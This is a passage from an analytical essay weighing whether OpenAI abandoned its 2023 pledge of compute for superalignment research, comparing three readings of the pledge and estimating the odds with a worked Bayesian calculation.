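OpenAI could probably count the compute its alignment researchers have used, and publishing that figure would clear up much of this. It already publishes its total capacity, and it can estimate the cost of its monitoring. It has also reported that its AI agents did 3.1 days of work for each day worked by a human (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*).

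OpenAI also has outsiders who might be able to check the result. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which it published in November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. Verifying an old compute pledge isn't obviously part of that job, but the assessors will work on site and talk to employees, so they would be well placed to do it if OpenAI agreed.

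### A verdict on each reading

Three readings of the pledge are now in play, and they lead to different verdicts.

| What OpenAI promised the compute for | Did it plainly refuse? | Did it make itself apparently unable to perform? | Chance that it gave the promise up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Superalignment team | Nearly: it denied having promised this | Yes, when it closed the team | Close to certain |
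| Research on aligning superintelligence, by any team | No | No | Roughly even |
| AI safety of any kind | No | No | Very low |

If the compute was for the team, OpenAI gave up the promise in May 2024, when it chose to close the team. A few months later, it told the senators that it had never owed the compute to one team alone. Denying a promise is not strictly the same as refusing to keep it, but nobody who heard this answer would expect the team to get its compute. OpenAI could set up the team again before July 2027, but there is no sign that it will, and the judges in the old marriage cases would not have let it rely on the mere possibility. This verdict is weaker because it depends on the opening summary of the announcement and ignores the explanation further down.

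The research reading matters most because it fits the whole announcement best. OpenAI has never said that it was giving up this research. In May 2024 it referred to its superalignment objectives, and that summer it said it was upholding the commitment. Nor has it made itself unable to keep the pledge, since it promised compute and has far more of that than it did in 2023. The loss of so many specialists was a better argument that it couldn't keep the pledge in August 2024, when perhaps 16 remained, but even then some of them were doing similar work on other teams.

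Suppose a critic began with a 20% chance that OpenAI would abandon the pledge, which seems fair for a company that scored well on its White House commitments. The closure might triple the odds, as in the invented example earlier. For the reports of refused requests, a factor of 1.5 is enough, because the shortage helped cause the resignations and perhaps the closure. The vague answer to the senators and the lack of any accounting since might raise the odds by another factor of 1.5. OpenAI's continued alignment work might halve them.

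0.25 × 3 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.84

Odds of 0.84 are a probability of about 46%. Starting at 10% would give 27%, and starting at 40% would give 69%. Other people would choose different ratios, and the last one is especially uncertain because so little is public about the work since 2024. But only quite hostile assumptions would raise the probability to the 75% or so that a journalist should want before stating as fact that OpenAI abandoned the pledge. Salib, writing days after the closure, had less reason to hesitate because Kokotajlo had not yet said that some of the research continued and OpenAI had not yet answered the senators.

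If the promise covered safety work of any kind, OpenAI did not abandon it, since the company has tested its models, paused training and paid for monitoring. But OpenAI described the promise this broadly a year after the announcement, once the team had gone. The broad version is so loose that keeping it is little evidence that the company funded the research it originally promised to pay for.

A charge of poor performance is much easier to support than a charge of abandonment. OpenAI announced a very large commitment and apparently never told the two leaders of the work when the compute would arrive. It turned down their requests for more compute, lost both of them within a week, and later described the promise to senators more loosely than it had in public. Almost all of this is true on any sensible reading of the pledge, so a critic can say it now.

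Unlike most safety pledges, the compute pledge also has a deadline. After 5 July 2027, OpenAI can no longer say that it still has time. If the company has published a figure by then and explained what it counted, outsiders can check whether the research got the promised compute. If it hasn't, they still won't know whether OpenAI broke the pledge, but it would be reasonable to expect the company to prove that it didn't.
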